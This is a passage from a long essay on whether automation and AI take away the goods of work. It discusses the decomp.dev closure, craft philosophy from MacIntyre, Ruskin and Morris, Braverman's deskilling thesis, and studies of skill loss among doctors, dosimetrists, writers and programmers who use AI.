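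On 15 October 2026 Luke Street, the creator of decomp.dev, who goes by "encounter", announced that he was closing the site. According to Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, Street switched off the public index and stopped accepting new projects, though he kept the existing project pages and their historical data. He ran the site alone as a hobby and could not police standards across hundreds of projects.

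Street complained that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". People were copying unfinished projects and using AI to "finish" them, sometimes against the wishes of the volunteers who had started them. Street called these copies "hostile forks". Others raced to release PC versions, known as ports, while volunteers were still working on the underlying code, and Street called these ports "half-baked" and "barely-functional". Street did not object to AI as such. The announcement quoted in Koebler's article says that AI can speed up decompilation considerably "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews", which is a more careful claim than the article's own description of decompilation as now trivially easy.

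VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Street also objected to people calling these ports "decomps" when their makers had no idea how the code worked. The ports were made by static recompilation, a quick method that translates a game's machine code into a form that runs on a PC without producing readable code. Street wrote that understanding the game had always been the volunteers' main purpose. The framework knitters had made a similar complaint about cut-ups, but the volunteers had no piece rate to defend.

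Other developers had been angry before the closure. In VGC's *Banjo-Kazooie PC port ‘decomp’ developer* (2026), DarioSamo, who led a fan-made port of that game, calls AI-generated ports "a race to the bottom" and "disrespectful", and says he had no part in a recent AI port of its sequel, *Banjo-Tooie*. Yarwood's *It's Insulting & Hurtful* (2026) reports that a volunteer decompiling *Beetle Adventure Racing* found the new AI versions hurtful. It also quotes the complaint that "any ethical hacker" would recognise "some guy's project", and presumably leave it alone.

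Some volunteers had welcomed AI. In December 2025 Willison described a man decompiling *Snowboard Kids 2*, whose chart on decomp.dev showed his work speeding up enormously after he switched to a newer Claude model. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to decompile just over half of a 2001 Game Boy Advance game that the writer loves. He was delighted when the tool found a hidden joke that had gone unnoticed for 25 years, and he thanked two people for their help. Both men used AI on their own projects, whereas the angriest complaints were about strangers.

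Much of the harm therefore came from bad manners. If everyone who used AI had asked before copying a project and had contributed something back, most of Street's complaints would not have arisen. The exception was his complaint about the meter. He had designed it as a game, and watching it rise was fun "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort". Once people could raise the number by paying for more computing, he wrote, it became "a hollow numbers game". Even considerate use of AI would have weakened the link between the number and the effort, and with it part of the recognition that volunteers had given one another.

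The volunteers mainly lost two of the four goods, community and recognition. Paying them would not have restored either, which supports the premise about money. Anyone can still decompile a game by hand and become very good at it, and players may get their ports sooner, although fewer of them now depend on any particular volunteer. But this evidence comes mostly from one organiser's announcement and a few angry developers, and nobody has counted how many volunteers gave up or how many were pleased with the new tools.

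### Finding the goods outside a job

The philosophers John Danaher and Mark Coeckelbergh, among others, reply that people can find these goods outside paid work, perhaps in a better form. If so, money only needs to give people the time to look for them, rather than replace them directly.

Tomer Perry made a similar case from experience in a comment on Gheaus's post. He plays board games, and he wrote that for many players, the other players are their most important community. Some of his friends who write code for a living feel they have not improved at it for years, yet they put huge effort into a competitive card game, training for tournaments and travelling to them. Perry's father was a great bus driver but felt he had stopped getting better after the first few years. Perry thinks that needing to earn a living from an activity often spoils it. He would rather loosen the connection between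 these goods and paid jobs than give everyone a fair share of good jobs.

These are anecdotes, but they show that some people find excellence and community outside paid work. The decompilers had also found both in an unpaid hobby before AI arrived. Gheaus argued that most people lack the time for this, not that it is impossible, and Perry admitted that his job and family had left him less time for games lately. Full pay for life would give the laid-off translator that time. The checker would still be working, so the reply does little for her unless her employer also shortens her hours.

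Perry made an exception for social status, which he thought was harder to get outside work. The translator could become a superb amateur and her neighbours could still think of her as someone who had lost her job. Their attitude might change if most of them had also stopped working. The reply is therefore more convincing as a description of a future society than as advice to someone whose friends still have jobs.

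The decompilers also show that leisure does not reliably protect people from automation. A hobby that ends in a useful product is exposed much as a job is, because other people may care only about the product. A card game is safer because its players want to play against one another and tournament organisers can forbid outside help. Anyone who advises displaced workers to look for meaning in their free time should therefore specify what kind of activity they mean.

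Scripter (2026) answers the optimists differently, arguing that meaning is tied to a person's history and cannot simply be moved from one activity to another. Suppose the translator has spent thirty years learning to write like an engineer in two languages. She may take up pottery, enjoy it and in time become good at it. She will then have excellence again in Gheaus and Herzog's sense, but not in the skill she spent thirty years learning. A framework knitter who had served a seven-year apprenticeship could have made the same objection.

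In an exchange under Gheaus's post, another reader, Siba Harb, suggested that a job could supply all four goods and still not be fulfilling. Gheaus agreed, and gave the example of a surgeon who has every good on the list but has stopped caring about surgery. She wrote that fulfilment depends partly on luck in finding something you care about and want to do yourself, not only want done. She did not think fulfilment belonged on a list of the goods of work. But if she is right about it, a new activity could supply all four goods and still not replace the old job.

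The argument from history applies best to people who have spent many years on work they cared about. It is weaker for the many people who willingly change careers and find the new work just as meaningful. It gives the packer no reason to want his old job back. It also cannot explain what would be wrong with a future where nobody learns to translate. A child who never takes up the craft has no history in it to lose, so if the child misses out on something, the skill must be worth having in its own right.

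## Why practising a skill may be valuable in itself

Suppose that in fifty years machines translate every manual as well as the best human translator ever did, and no child learns to do it. Readers lose nothing, and no translators are left to grieve for their work. If something is still missing, it must be the practice of translating.

People can value a skill for at least three reasons. It is a means to good products, which in this case the machines supply. Practising it also develops a person, who learns to notice and judge things that a beginner misses. And it makes the person part of a tradition of people who have worked out over generations what counts as doing the thing well. A child who learned the cello instead of translation would still develop herself, but she would not become a translator. So personal development is a reason to learn some demanding skill, but only tradition is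 a reason to keep a particular one.

### Goods inside and outside a craft

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known account of such traditions in *After Virtue* (1981), where he called them practices. Sinnicks and Reeves (2025), in *Recognition, Craft, and the Elusiveness of ‘Good Work’*, quote his definition of a practice as a complex, cooperative, socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards gain goods "internal to that form of activity", and over time their efforts extend both what people can do and their ideas of what is worth aiming at.

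Guild of St George's *a new world on which the world should travel* describes a knife maker called Mitchell who works alone and measures by hand and eye, so no two of his knives are identical. The money he earns is an external good, because he could have earned it by selling insurance, and so is any fame. The internal goods include seeing that the curve of a blade is right and appreciating how another maker solved the same problem. He could gain these only by making knives or doing something very like it. MacIntyre thought that people without experience of a practice cannot judge its internal goods, which may be why an outsider can compare a handmade knife with a factory one and see nothing to regret.

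A lifetime income would replace the external goods of a craft but not the internal ones. If a factory took all of Mitchell's customers and paid him his old income, he could still make knives every day and so keep the internal goods. MacIntyre's distinction explains why nobody can buy these goods, but it doesn't settle whether automation destroys them.

MacIntyre also defined a practice more narrowly than many of his admirers do. He counted architecture as a practice but not bricklaying. By the same standard, shaping a stocking may have been only a technique, and the practice was the whole trade of framework knitting, with its rules about training and quality. This fits the knitters' own emphasis on the trade's rules in 1812.

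### Ruskin on perfect finish

The art critic John Ruskin was more interested in what a day's work does to the worker. His chapter *The Nature of Gothic*, from *The Stones of Venice* (1851–53), contains an argument that can be set out in five steps:

1. An ordinary workman makes mistakes when he thinks for himself about a design.
2. A buyer who insists on a perfect finish can therefore get it only from workmen who copy without thinking.
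3. Copying for ten hours a day turns a man into a tool.
4. This harm is worse than any roughness in the goods.
5. Therefore nobody should demand an exact finish for its own sake, but only where it serves "some practical or noble end".

Ruskin's main example was glass. English glass was clear and accurately cut, but its maker thought only about matching the pattern. The maker of old Venetian glass invented a new design for every piece, though the glass was muddy and clumsily cut, and Ruskin admitted that some of it was ugly. He considered giving the gifted workman a studio and having common workmen blow the glass to his designs. He rejected this because he believed that, in small and free designs, one person's hands cannot fully carry out another person's thought, and that the arrangement would divide society into "morbid thinkers, and miserable workers".

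The first two steps are the weakest. Ruskin conceded that Leonardo and Michelangelo could invent freely and still finish their work exquisitely, so invention and fine finish conflict only for less skilled workers. Better training might then help the workman more than a public taste for rough goods. Ruskin's history is also doubtful, because he inferred that medieval carvers were free from the strange look of their goblins, which bored carvers could also have produced. In *Better Work*, the philosopher Habgood-Coote calls this account of medieval labour "somewhat speculative".

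Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion does not count against machines as such. One of Ruskin's worst cases of degrading labour was done by hand. Men making glass beads sat all day chopping glass rods into fragments, their hands trembling constantly. He compared buying the beads to slave-trading. A machine that chopped the rods would have ended the harm he described. He also warned that valuing manual labour for its own sake was as great a mistake as despising it when the worker's intellect directs it.

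### Morris on useful work

William Morris, the designer and socialist, reprinted Ruskin's chapter in 1892 with a preface calling it one of the century's few "necessary and inevitable utterances". His own lecture, *Useful Work versus Useless Toil* (1885), begins by attacking the belief that all labour is good in itself. Morris argued that work is worth doing only if it offers hope, of which he named three kinds: rest afterwards, a product worth having, and pleasure in the work itself. In his view, work that offers these makes life lighter, and people are right to refuse work that offers none of them, because it is a curse.

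Morris set a standard for each hope. The rest had to be long enough, and the product had to be something that a person "neither a fool nor an ascetic" would want. In the passage that This Public Address quotes, the pleasure had to be strong enough for people to notice it while they worked, and not a mere habit that they would miss as a fidgety man misses the bit of string he plays with. This distinction weakens one common kind of evidence for the Luddite objection. A redundant worker's sadness does not show that the job was good, since he may only miss the habit. Evidence that he enjoyed the work when he had it would be better.

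In another lecture, *The Aims of Art*, Morris wrote that a skilled worker's pleasure increases with the freedom and individuality of the work. His view is similar to Ruskin's, but he judged work by the pleasure it gave the worker, while Ruskin looked first for the thought in it.

If a machine makes an equally good product and the worker keeps full pay, he can rest whenever he likes, which secures the first of Morris's three hopes. The second, the hope of making a product, becomes much weaker because the product will exist whether he works or not. He can still take pleasure in the work, which is the third, but Morris asked for all three. By Morris's standard, knitting a stocking by hand next to a machine that makes identical ones is probably a pleasant pastime rather than useful work. In his novel *News from Nowhere* (1890), Morris avoids this difficulty by imagining a society that is short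 of work. Everyone has at least two trades, and Habgood-Coote notes that the citizens run schemes to make sure there is enough useful work to go round.

### What resistant material teaches

A later writer, the sociologist Richard Sennett, describes what a craft develops in the person who practises it. In *The Troubled Craftsman*, an extract published by Arquitectura Viva, he repeats a common estimate that a master carpenter or musician needs about ten thousand hours of experience. He writes that beginners struggle just to get things to work, while skilled people become more attentive to problems. At a high level, he says, technique stops being mechanical, and people "can feel fully and think deeply what they are doing". He concludes that separating the hand from the head harms the head.

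Matthew Crawford, who left a think tank to open a motorcycle repair shop, argues in *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009) that skilled manual work involves a form of thinking that office work rules out. A motorcycle will not start if the mechanic has replaced the wrong part, however well they explain the repair, whereas a report can persuade a manager even if it is wrong.

In *Good Work*, Clark draws on both writers to state two conditions for developing a skill. The first is a complex object, such as music, carpentry or medicine, in which overcoming one difficulty reveals others. The second is a self-directed approach to it. The worker moves between close detail and a view of the whole, tries different methods, learns from the resistance each one meets, and finds problems as well as solving those that other people set. An assembly line can produce something as complex as a car and still fail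 the second condition, because each worker performs one operation.

Clark illustrates the difference with two men the broadcaster Studs Terkel interviewed. Carl Murray Bates, a stonemason, said he daydreamed about stone and never watched for quitting time. Mike Lefevre, a labourer in a steel mill, said it was hard to take pride in "a bridge you're never gonna cross". Both jobs involved heavy work and repetition. Clark does not object to repetition, since a musician improves by practising scales. But he thinks being happily absorbed is not enough, because a person also has to step back and judge how the work is going.

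Clark bases his explanation of why this matters on perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing and using important human capacities. On this view, a contented person who never masters anything has missed something. Many philosophers would disagree and say that a life is good if the person living it is satisfied. Clark replies that people can want and enjoy things that are bad for them, such as cigarettes or a disastrous marriage. But smokers fall ill and unhappy spouses have regrets, so his opponents can say that these things are bad because they lead to dissatisfaction later. The contented person with no skills is not dissatisfied, so they would say that this person has missed nothing. Whether the child in the opening example has lost anything depends largely on which side is right, and Clark acknowledges that he has only begun to argue for his.

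His second argument does not depend on perfectionism. He cites the philosopher Adina Schwartz, who reviewed evidence that people in routine jobs become less inclined to pursue their own goals outside work. If so, dull work also spoils the leisure that is supposed to make up for it. It is hard to establish which causes which, though, because people with less drive may be more likely to end up in routine jobs.

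### Drudgery, new skills and nostalgia

Much work before the factories was nothing like Bates's stone-laying. Croppers had to lift heavy shears all day, and machines did not cause the drudgery of Ruskin's bead-makers. Defenders of craft can reply that they praise only skilled work, and Morris wanted as little useless toil as possible. The reply is sound, but those who make it must give up the claim that machines replaced a world of contented craftsmen, and they need some way of telling skilled work from drudgery. Habgood-Coote points out that a supermarket picker has to know where everything is and judge what would make a fair substitute, although employers call the job unskilled. He still thinks that such jobs take less skill than building a house and do not offer the steady improvement that a craft does.

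Economic change also creates skills. The framework knitters were proud of a skill that existed only because somebody had mechanised hand-knitting. If personal development is what matters, a new skill can be as good as an old one, provided it meets Clark's two conditions. A tradition is harder to replace, because the standards of stocking-making do not carry over to programming. The speed of change is also a reason to worry, even if every new skill is as good as the one it replaces. At forty hours a week, Sennett's ten thousand hours of practice take about five years. If tools changed so completely every three years that workers had to start again, people would always be learning and few would reach the level at which, according to Sennett, technique stops being mechanical.

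Another objection is that only comfortable people long for craft. Habgood-Coote discusses this longing in "Skill Nostalgia" (Aeon, July 2026). A passage that Fitzgerald (2026) chose for Longreads lists television contests in baking and blacksmithing, the more than five million sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, French workers' jackets that luxury fashion houses sell to people who will never work in a factory, and "nonnamaxxing", the fashion for living like a Mediterranean peasant. Il Foglio's *Baking, pottery, hand sewing* (2026) remarks that it matters when these grandmothers ("nonne" in Italian) were born, and mentions their pensions. Making pasta by hand is more appealing to someone who has a pension and could buy pasta instead.

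Fitzgerald describes the essay as taking this nostalgia seriously, as a way to recover ideals that could improve the future. Habgood-Coote had defended a similar view in *Better Work*, where he wrote about the *umarell*, the Bolognese word for a retired man who spends his days watching building sites and offering advice. Critics of work could say that such a man has simply adapted to a society organised around jobs. Habgood-Coote thinks it more charitable to suppose that the man wants something that is good for him, namely work that improves both him and his town. Habgood-Coote also admits that nostalgia can bring back old hierarchies along with the skills, and criticises Crawford for offering a remedy meant for men.

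The television contests are poor evidence either way, since people also enjoy watching surgery and car chases. Better evidence comes from workers who were too poor to be nostalgic, such as Lefevre, who was not a hobbyist. Sinnicks and Reeves add that workers in the early twentieth century campaigned against hollow, one-sided labour, and that it would be condescending to tell them they were wrong about their own jobs.

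### What chess and hand-knitting preserve

Computers play chess better than any person, and machines knit faster and more evenly, yet millions of people still play chess or knit. This is good evidence that practising a skill can be worthwhile even when nobody needs the result. It also counts against the strongest version of the Luddite objection, that it is pointless for people to do something once a machine does it better.

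Chess survives automation especially well because the aim is to beat another person under agreed rules. Sinnicks and Reeves imagine someone who works through the old games of José Raúl Capablanca, the Cuban world champion, to rediscover what he had understood. She exercises strategic imagination, an internal good of chess, although she discovers nothing new and has no particular claim on anyone's admiration. Someone who learns from a computer's games could gain the same good, but she could not easily extend chess as a practice, which is part of MacIntyre's definition of a practice. However, very few players ever did that, and the rest still had reason to play.

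Hand-knitting is closer to the Luddites' case, because it makes something useful. A hobby knitter keeps the pleasure, the developing judgement and the company of other knitters. But she no longer has customers who need her stockings, so she loses the discipline of making what somebody else requires. She also has less time to practise. At five hours a week, ten thousand hours take about 38 years, so a craft practised only as a hobby will probably have many competent practitioners and few masters, and having few masters makes the craft harder to teach.

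The popularity of chess and knitting does not show that people will keep up every skill that machines take over, because some skills are easier to practise as hobbies than others. Knitting needs little equipment, and a person can stop at any time. Cropping needed a workshop, heavy shears and a supply of woollen cloth that somebody else had already woven.

### Why neither craft nor recognition is enough

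A hobby knitter practises a craft that nobody depends on, while many cleaners do work that others depend on but that leaves little room for skill. Sinnicks and Reeves examine two theories, one that would explain what is good about the knitter's craft and one that would explain what is good about the cleaners' work. They argue that neither is a reliable way to distinguish good work from bad.

According to the craft theory, the value of work lies in the activity itself. Applied strictly, MacIntyre's definition fits people like Picasso and Beethoven, who changed what others thought their art could do, but excludes nearly everyone with a job. A looser reading fits almost any job and so no longer separates good work from bad. Two of MacIntyre's followers, Ron Beadle and Kelvin Knight, suggest enriching a university cleaner's job by including her in decisions about the purpose of the university.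 Sinnicks and Reeves reply that this adds a different activity without improving cleaning, just as switching to chess does not improve noughts and crosses. They are right that cleaning stays the same, though the cleaner might still welcome the change to her job.

According to the recognition theory, which Sinnicks and Reeves trace to Hegel and the contemporary philosopher Axel Honneth, the value of work lies in contributing to society and having others esteem the contribution. One difficulty is that a market can reward people well for doing harm, as when a marketing expert persuades people to spend more on online gambling. Another is that monotonous work can be useful, honourable and widely admired and still be bad for the person who does it. Honneth interprets the demand for more skilled work as a demand for esteem. Sinnicks and Reeves reply that the workers who made this demand were usually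 confident that their work was valuable, and wanted it to be less stifling.

Sinnicks and Reeves do not offer a theory of their own, so they leave open how much of each good a job needs. But their argument applies directly to a translator who now checks a machine's drafts. Even if her employer sincerely and publicly praised her contribution, the checking could still be bad for her.

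## Whether machines and AI make workers less skilled

A translator who now checks a machine's drafts may be losing her skill, or she may be using most of it on a different task. "Deskilling" can mean that workers lose a skill they once had, that beginners never acquire it, or that the job no longer requires it, even though the people who do the job are as capable as ever. To show that workers have lost a skill, a researcher has to test the same people at two dates. To show that beginners are failing to learn it, she has to compare them with beginners who learned another way. To show that the job now requires less skill, she only needs to describe the job before and after the change.

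### Braverman and the Babbage principle

The best-known theory of deskilling is about jobs. Harry Braverman, an American socialist who had trained as a coppersmith, set it out in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers make work less skilled in steps:

1. Managers study how skilled workers do a job and write the knowledge down.
2. Planning moves to an office, and workers carry out instructions.
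3. Managers divide the job into small operations.
4. They give the operations that need little training to cheaper workers.
5. New workers learn a single operation, so fewer people ever learn the whole trade.

Braverman thought managers also wanted control over the work, but lower wages would have been reason enough to divide it. Economists call this way of saving on wages the Babbage principle, after the mathematician Charles Babbage, who explained it in 1832. Adam Smith had argued that dividing work makes people faster, and Babbage added that it lets an employer pay for skill only where the work requires it. In the pin factory he described, a boy earned 4½ pence a day and the best-paid man earned 6 shillings, sixteen times as much. If one worker had made whole pins, the master would have had to pay him the man's wage even for the time he spent on the boy's task.

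Suppose a job takes ten hours, two of them difficult and eight simple. A craftsman who can do all of it earns £30 an hour, so the job costs £300. If the employer keeps him for the two difficult hours and pays someone else £12 an hour for the other eight, the job costs £60 plus £96, or £156. The cost falls by almost half, although nobody works any faster and there is no new machine. An employer with fifty such jobs now needs 100 hours of craftsmen's time instead of 500, so most of the craftsmen lose their jobs. The few who stay do only difficult work, and may even get better at it. Midlands hosiers made the same kind of saving when they switched from shaped stockings to cut-ups.

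### Objections to Braverman

Critics replied that the same changes create skilled jobs elsewhere, since people must design, build and repair the machines. Braverman knew that official figures showed a more skilled workforce, but he distrusted them. American census statisticians had classed factory operatives as "semi-skilled" because they tended machines, so a farm labourer who moved to an assembly line counted as having gained skill. This is a good objection to the figures, but it doesn't show that the new engineers and mechanics were too few to matter.

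Other critics thought that Braverman had portrayed workers as too passive. The economist Andrew Friedman argued in *Industry and Labour* (1977) that employers often left skilled workers a good deal of discretion because they needed the workers' cooperation or feared their unions. If so, the five steps describe what employers would like to do, and how far they get depends on the trade.

Averages also hide differences between trades. Kenneth Spenner, a sociologist who reviewed the American research in 1983, found that studies of the whole workforce mostly showed little change or a slight rise in skill, while case studies of single trades more often showed a decline. Both can be right, because some trades lose skill while others gain it. The croppers lost their trade in the same decades that engineering workshops were training new kinds of mechanic, and a cropper could not have judged his prospects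 from an average of the two.

It is also not obvious which jobs are skilled. Anne Phillips and Barbara Taylor argued in 1980 that employers and male workers often called a job unskilled because women did it. The low pay of the women who made cut-ups is therefore poor evidence of how much skill the work required.

Braverman's account only partly fits AI. Under the Babbage principle, the expensive worker keeps the hard part of the job. But AI can take over work that people find difficult, such as drafting a translation or planning a course of radiation treatment, and leave the skilled worker to check the result. Braverman's theory does not predict whether that worker will need less skill.

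### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on losing an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems can now mark possible growths on the screen.

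*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, and the study mainly compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall, roughly the range compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

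Another change that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

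Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who had grown used to the system became less motivated and less focused without it. Such a lapse of attention would still harm a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed, but the doctor could recover from it quickly.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

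| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Six of the 13 doctors did worse, five did better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The studies also used different measures, and a decline confined to very small growths would not appear in the Norwegian figures. But the Norwegian trial had enough examinations by experienced doctors to make a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely.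 It is less informative about beginners, because three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last period, and all seven were gaining experience throughout.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after they began using it, and doctors whose rates were already high learned faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal", although doctors may improve over three years through practice alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. On present evidence, temporary inattention explains the Polish result better than permanent loss of skill does.

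### Cancer specialists and professional writers

Staff who plan radiation treatment have described a slower change that is harder to measure. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study at a five-site hospital system that had begun using AI to draft treatment plans. Dosimetrists, the specialists who work out how to hit a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, could adjust the drafts. The 42 participants were 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

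Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But one dosimetrist, who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

Nearly all of this evidence is testimony. The only test of skill was an informal exercise in which "a couple of dosimetrists" made a plan without AI. It reportedly took them longer than it used to, but the paper gives no times. The paper also attributes remarks to physicists numbered 13 and 14, although it lists only twelve. Some staff had a practical reason to stress the AI's limits, since one team used its records of AI errors to prevent a staff cut. The drop in candidate plans is better evidence because a researcher observed it. But it shows only a change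 in the dosimetrist's habits, and she might still have been able to make four good plans if asked.

Some of the staff practised deliberately. One made at least one plan a week without AI. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the system's plan before running the system, and the closest won a coffee. These habits may well have preserved people's skills, but nobody tested whether they did.

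Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) found a similar tension among the 403 professional writers they surveyed for *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. Those who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills. Those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but their habits suggested that their skills would decline. Writers who strongly held both attitudes reported high productivity and high skill maintenance. The researchers asked about habits because people may not notice their own decline, and they surveyed each writer only once, so the results can't show that anyone's writing got worse or that seeing AI as a rival would have helped.

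### Learning to program with an assistant

Beginners have no skill to lose yet, but they risk finishing the work without learning how to do it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this on 52 programmers. Each had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to finish as fast as possible. They then all took a quiz on the library without AI.

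The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

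The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think that they learned from doing so. From screen recordings, they also sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
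| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the last three groups did about as well as those without AI, or better. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny. The study also randomly assigned only who had AI, and the programmers who had it chose how to work with it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

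The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people would remember a month later, or how quickly they could catch up if they needed Trio again. Newer coding agents can carry out a whole task with little direction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from these agents than from a chat assistant, because writing a question for a chat assistant makes people think about the problem.

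They also cite an earlier study of consultants without technical training, who did better at data science with AI but lost the advantage without it. The study compared AI to an "exoskeleton", which leaves its wearer no weaker than before once it comes off. By this comparison, the consultants had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one they already had.

A tool's design can affect learning. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes an AI tool built for learners. In one study, its users' immediate learning gains were 0.56 standard deviations larger than those of people with an ordinary assistant (confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over an AI set up to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. The result is a reason to choose a teaching tool over an ordinary assistant, but neither comparison included people who learned without AI, so it does not show that a beginner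 should use AI at all.

### Freelancers who correct AI output

A job can require less skill even if no worker's ability has changed. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this is happening to freelancers. A client who used to commission an article now generates a draft with AI and pays someone a lower fee to correct it. The freelancer corrects drafts in the hours when she used to practise writing, and she has no employer to train her in anything else. As the models improve, clients will need less correction too, and Rajpal argues that by then she will have lost her old craft without learning a new one.

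Rajpal's workshop paper is mostly argument and presents no dataset. The claim that clients hire freelancers to correct AI output rests on interviews that Rajpal had not yet published, and Rajpal does not say how many people were interviewed. The paper also cites published studies that found demand for freelance writing and coding fell after ChatGPT appeared, and freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost contracts and earnings. Those findings concern income, and Rajpal reports no test of whether any freelancer now writes or programs less well.

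Translation is an older example of the same change. Well before ChatGPT, translators were correcting machine drafts, a job called post-editing, for less than they would have earned translating from scratch. Rajpal notes that post-editing can take more care than ordinary translation because the draft reads fluently even where it is wrong.

Rajpal writes that catching a plausible bug can require more seniority than writing the code, but also describes years of such work as "low-skill repair". If checking requires that much seniority, the job has not become less skilled, and clients are simply underpaying for it. Both claims can be true only if checking relies on judgement that people gain by producing work themselves, and does little to renew that judgement. An experienced translator could then check drafts well for years, while a beginner who started as a checker might never learn to do it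 properly. Shen and Tamkin's result on finding errors gives some support to this, but their experiment lasted about an hour, which is too short to show how skills change over a career.

### Better results with AI, weaker ability without it

An employer may measure what a worker achieves with a machine, but this can improve while the worker's skill without the machine declines. A dosimetrist, for example, could produce more and better radiation treatment plans every year while becoming slower at making one by hand.

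A loss of skill can also make AI look more helpful than it is. Before the Polish centres had AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. After it arrived, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. AI seems to help by about three percentage points if only the later figures are compared, but both are below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped.

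How much this loss of skill matters depends partly on how often people have to work without the machine. Suppose that doctors at a hospital found adenomas in 28% of examinations before AI, and now find them in 22% without it and 30% with it. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found about the same eight-point gap between examinations with and without AI. The hospital's overall rate would be higher than before only if it used AI in more than three quarters of examinations. If it used AI in half of them, the rate would fall to 26%.

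Using AI in every examination would solve that problem as long as the system never broke down, but someone would still need to be able to recognise its mistakes. One oncologist in Ehsan and colleagues' study said that in one month staff had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. Doctors cannot undo a dose of radiation. The loss of skill matters much less where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. A programmer who has AI write a script to rename some files can check the file names afterwards, so it makes little practical difference that she could not have written the script herself.

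A profession can also rely for a long time on people who trained before it adopted the machine. In the radiation study, experienced staff seemed to know when to distrust the system, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too readily, even in complex cases. Managers could therefore see good results for years and not realize until the older specialists retired that nobody had learned the skills to replace them.

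## Control over how the work is done

A worker can keep all her skill and still lose control over how she uses it. A translator, for example, might read a manual through, start with the hardest chapter and do her best work before lunch. Her employer then installs software that sends her one sentence at a time, in a fixed order, with ninety seconds for each. She still translates every sentence herself, the sentences are just as difficult, and her salary is the same. But she has lost autonomy, which is control over the method, pace and order of her work. If her income continued after she resigned, she could escape the software, but she still could not do her old job in her old way.

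### From the cottage to the factory

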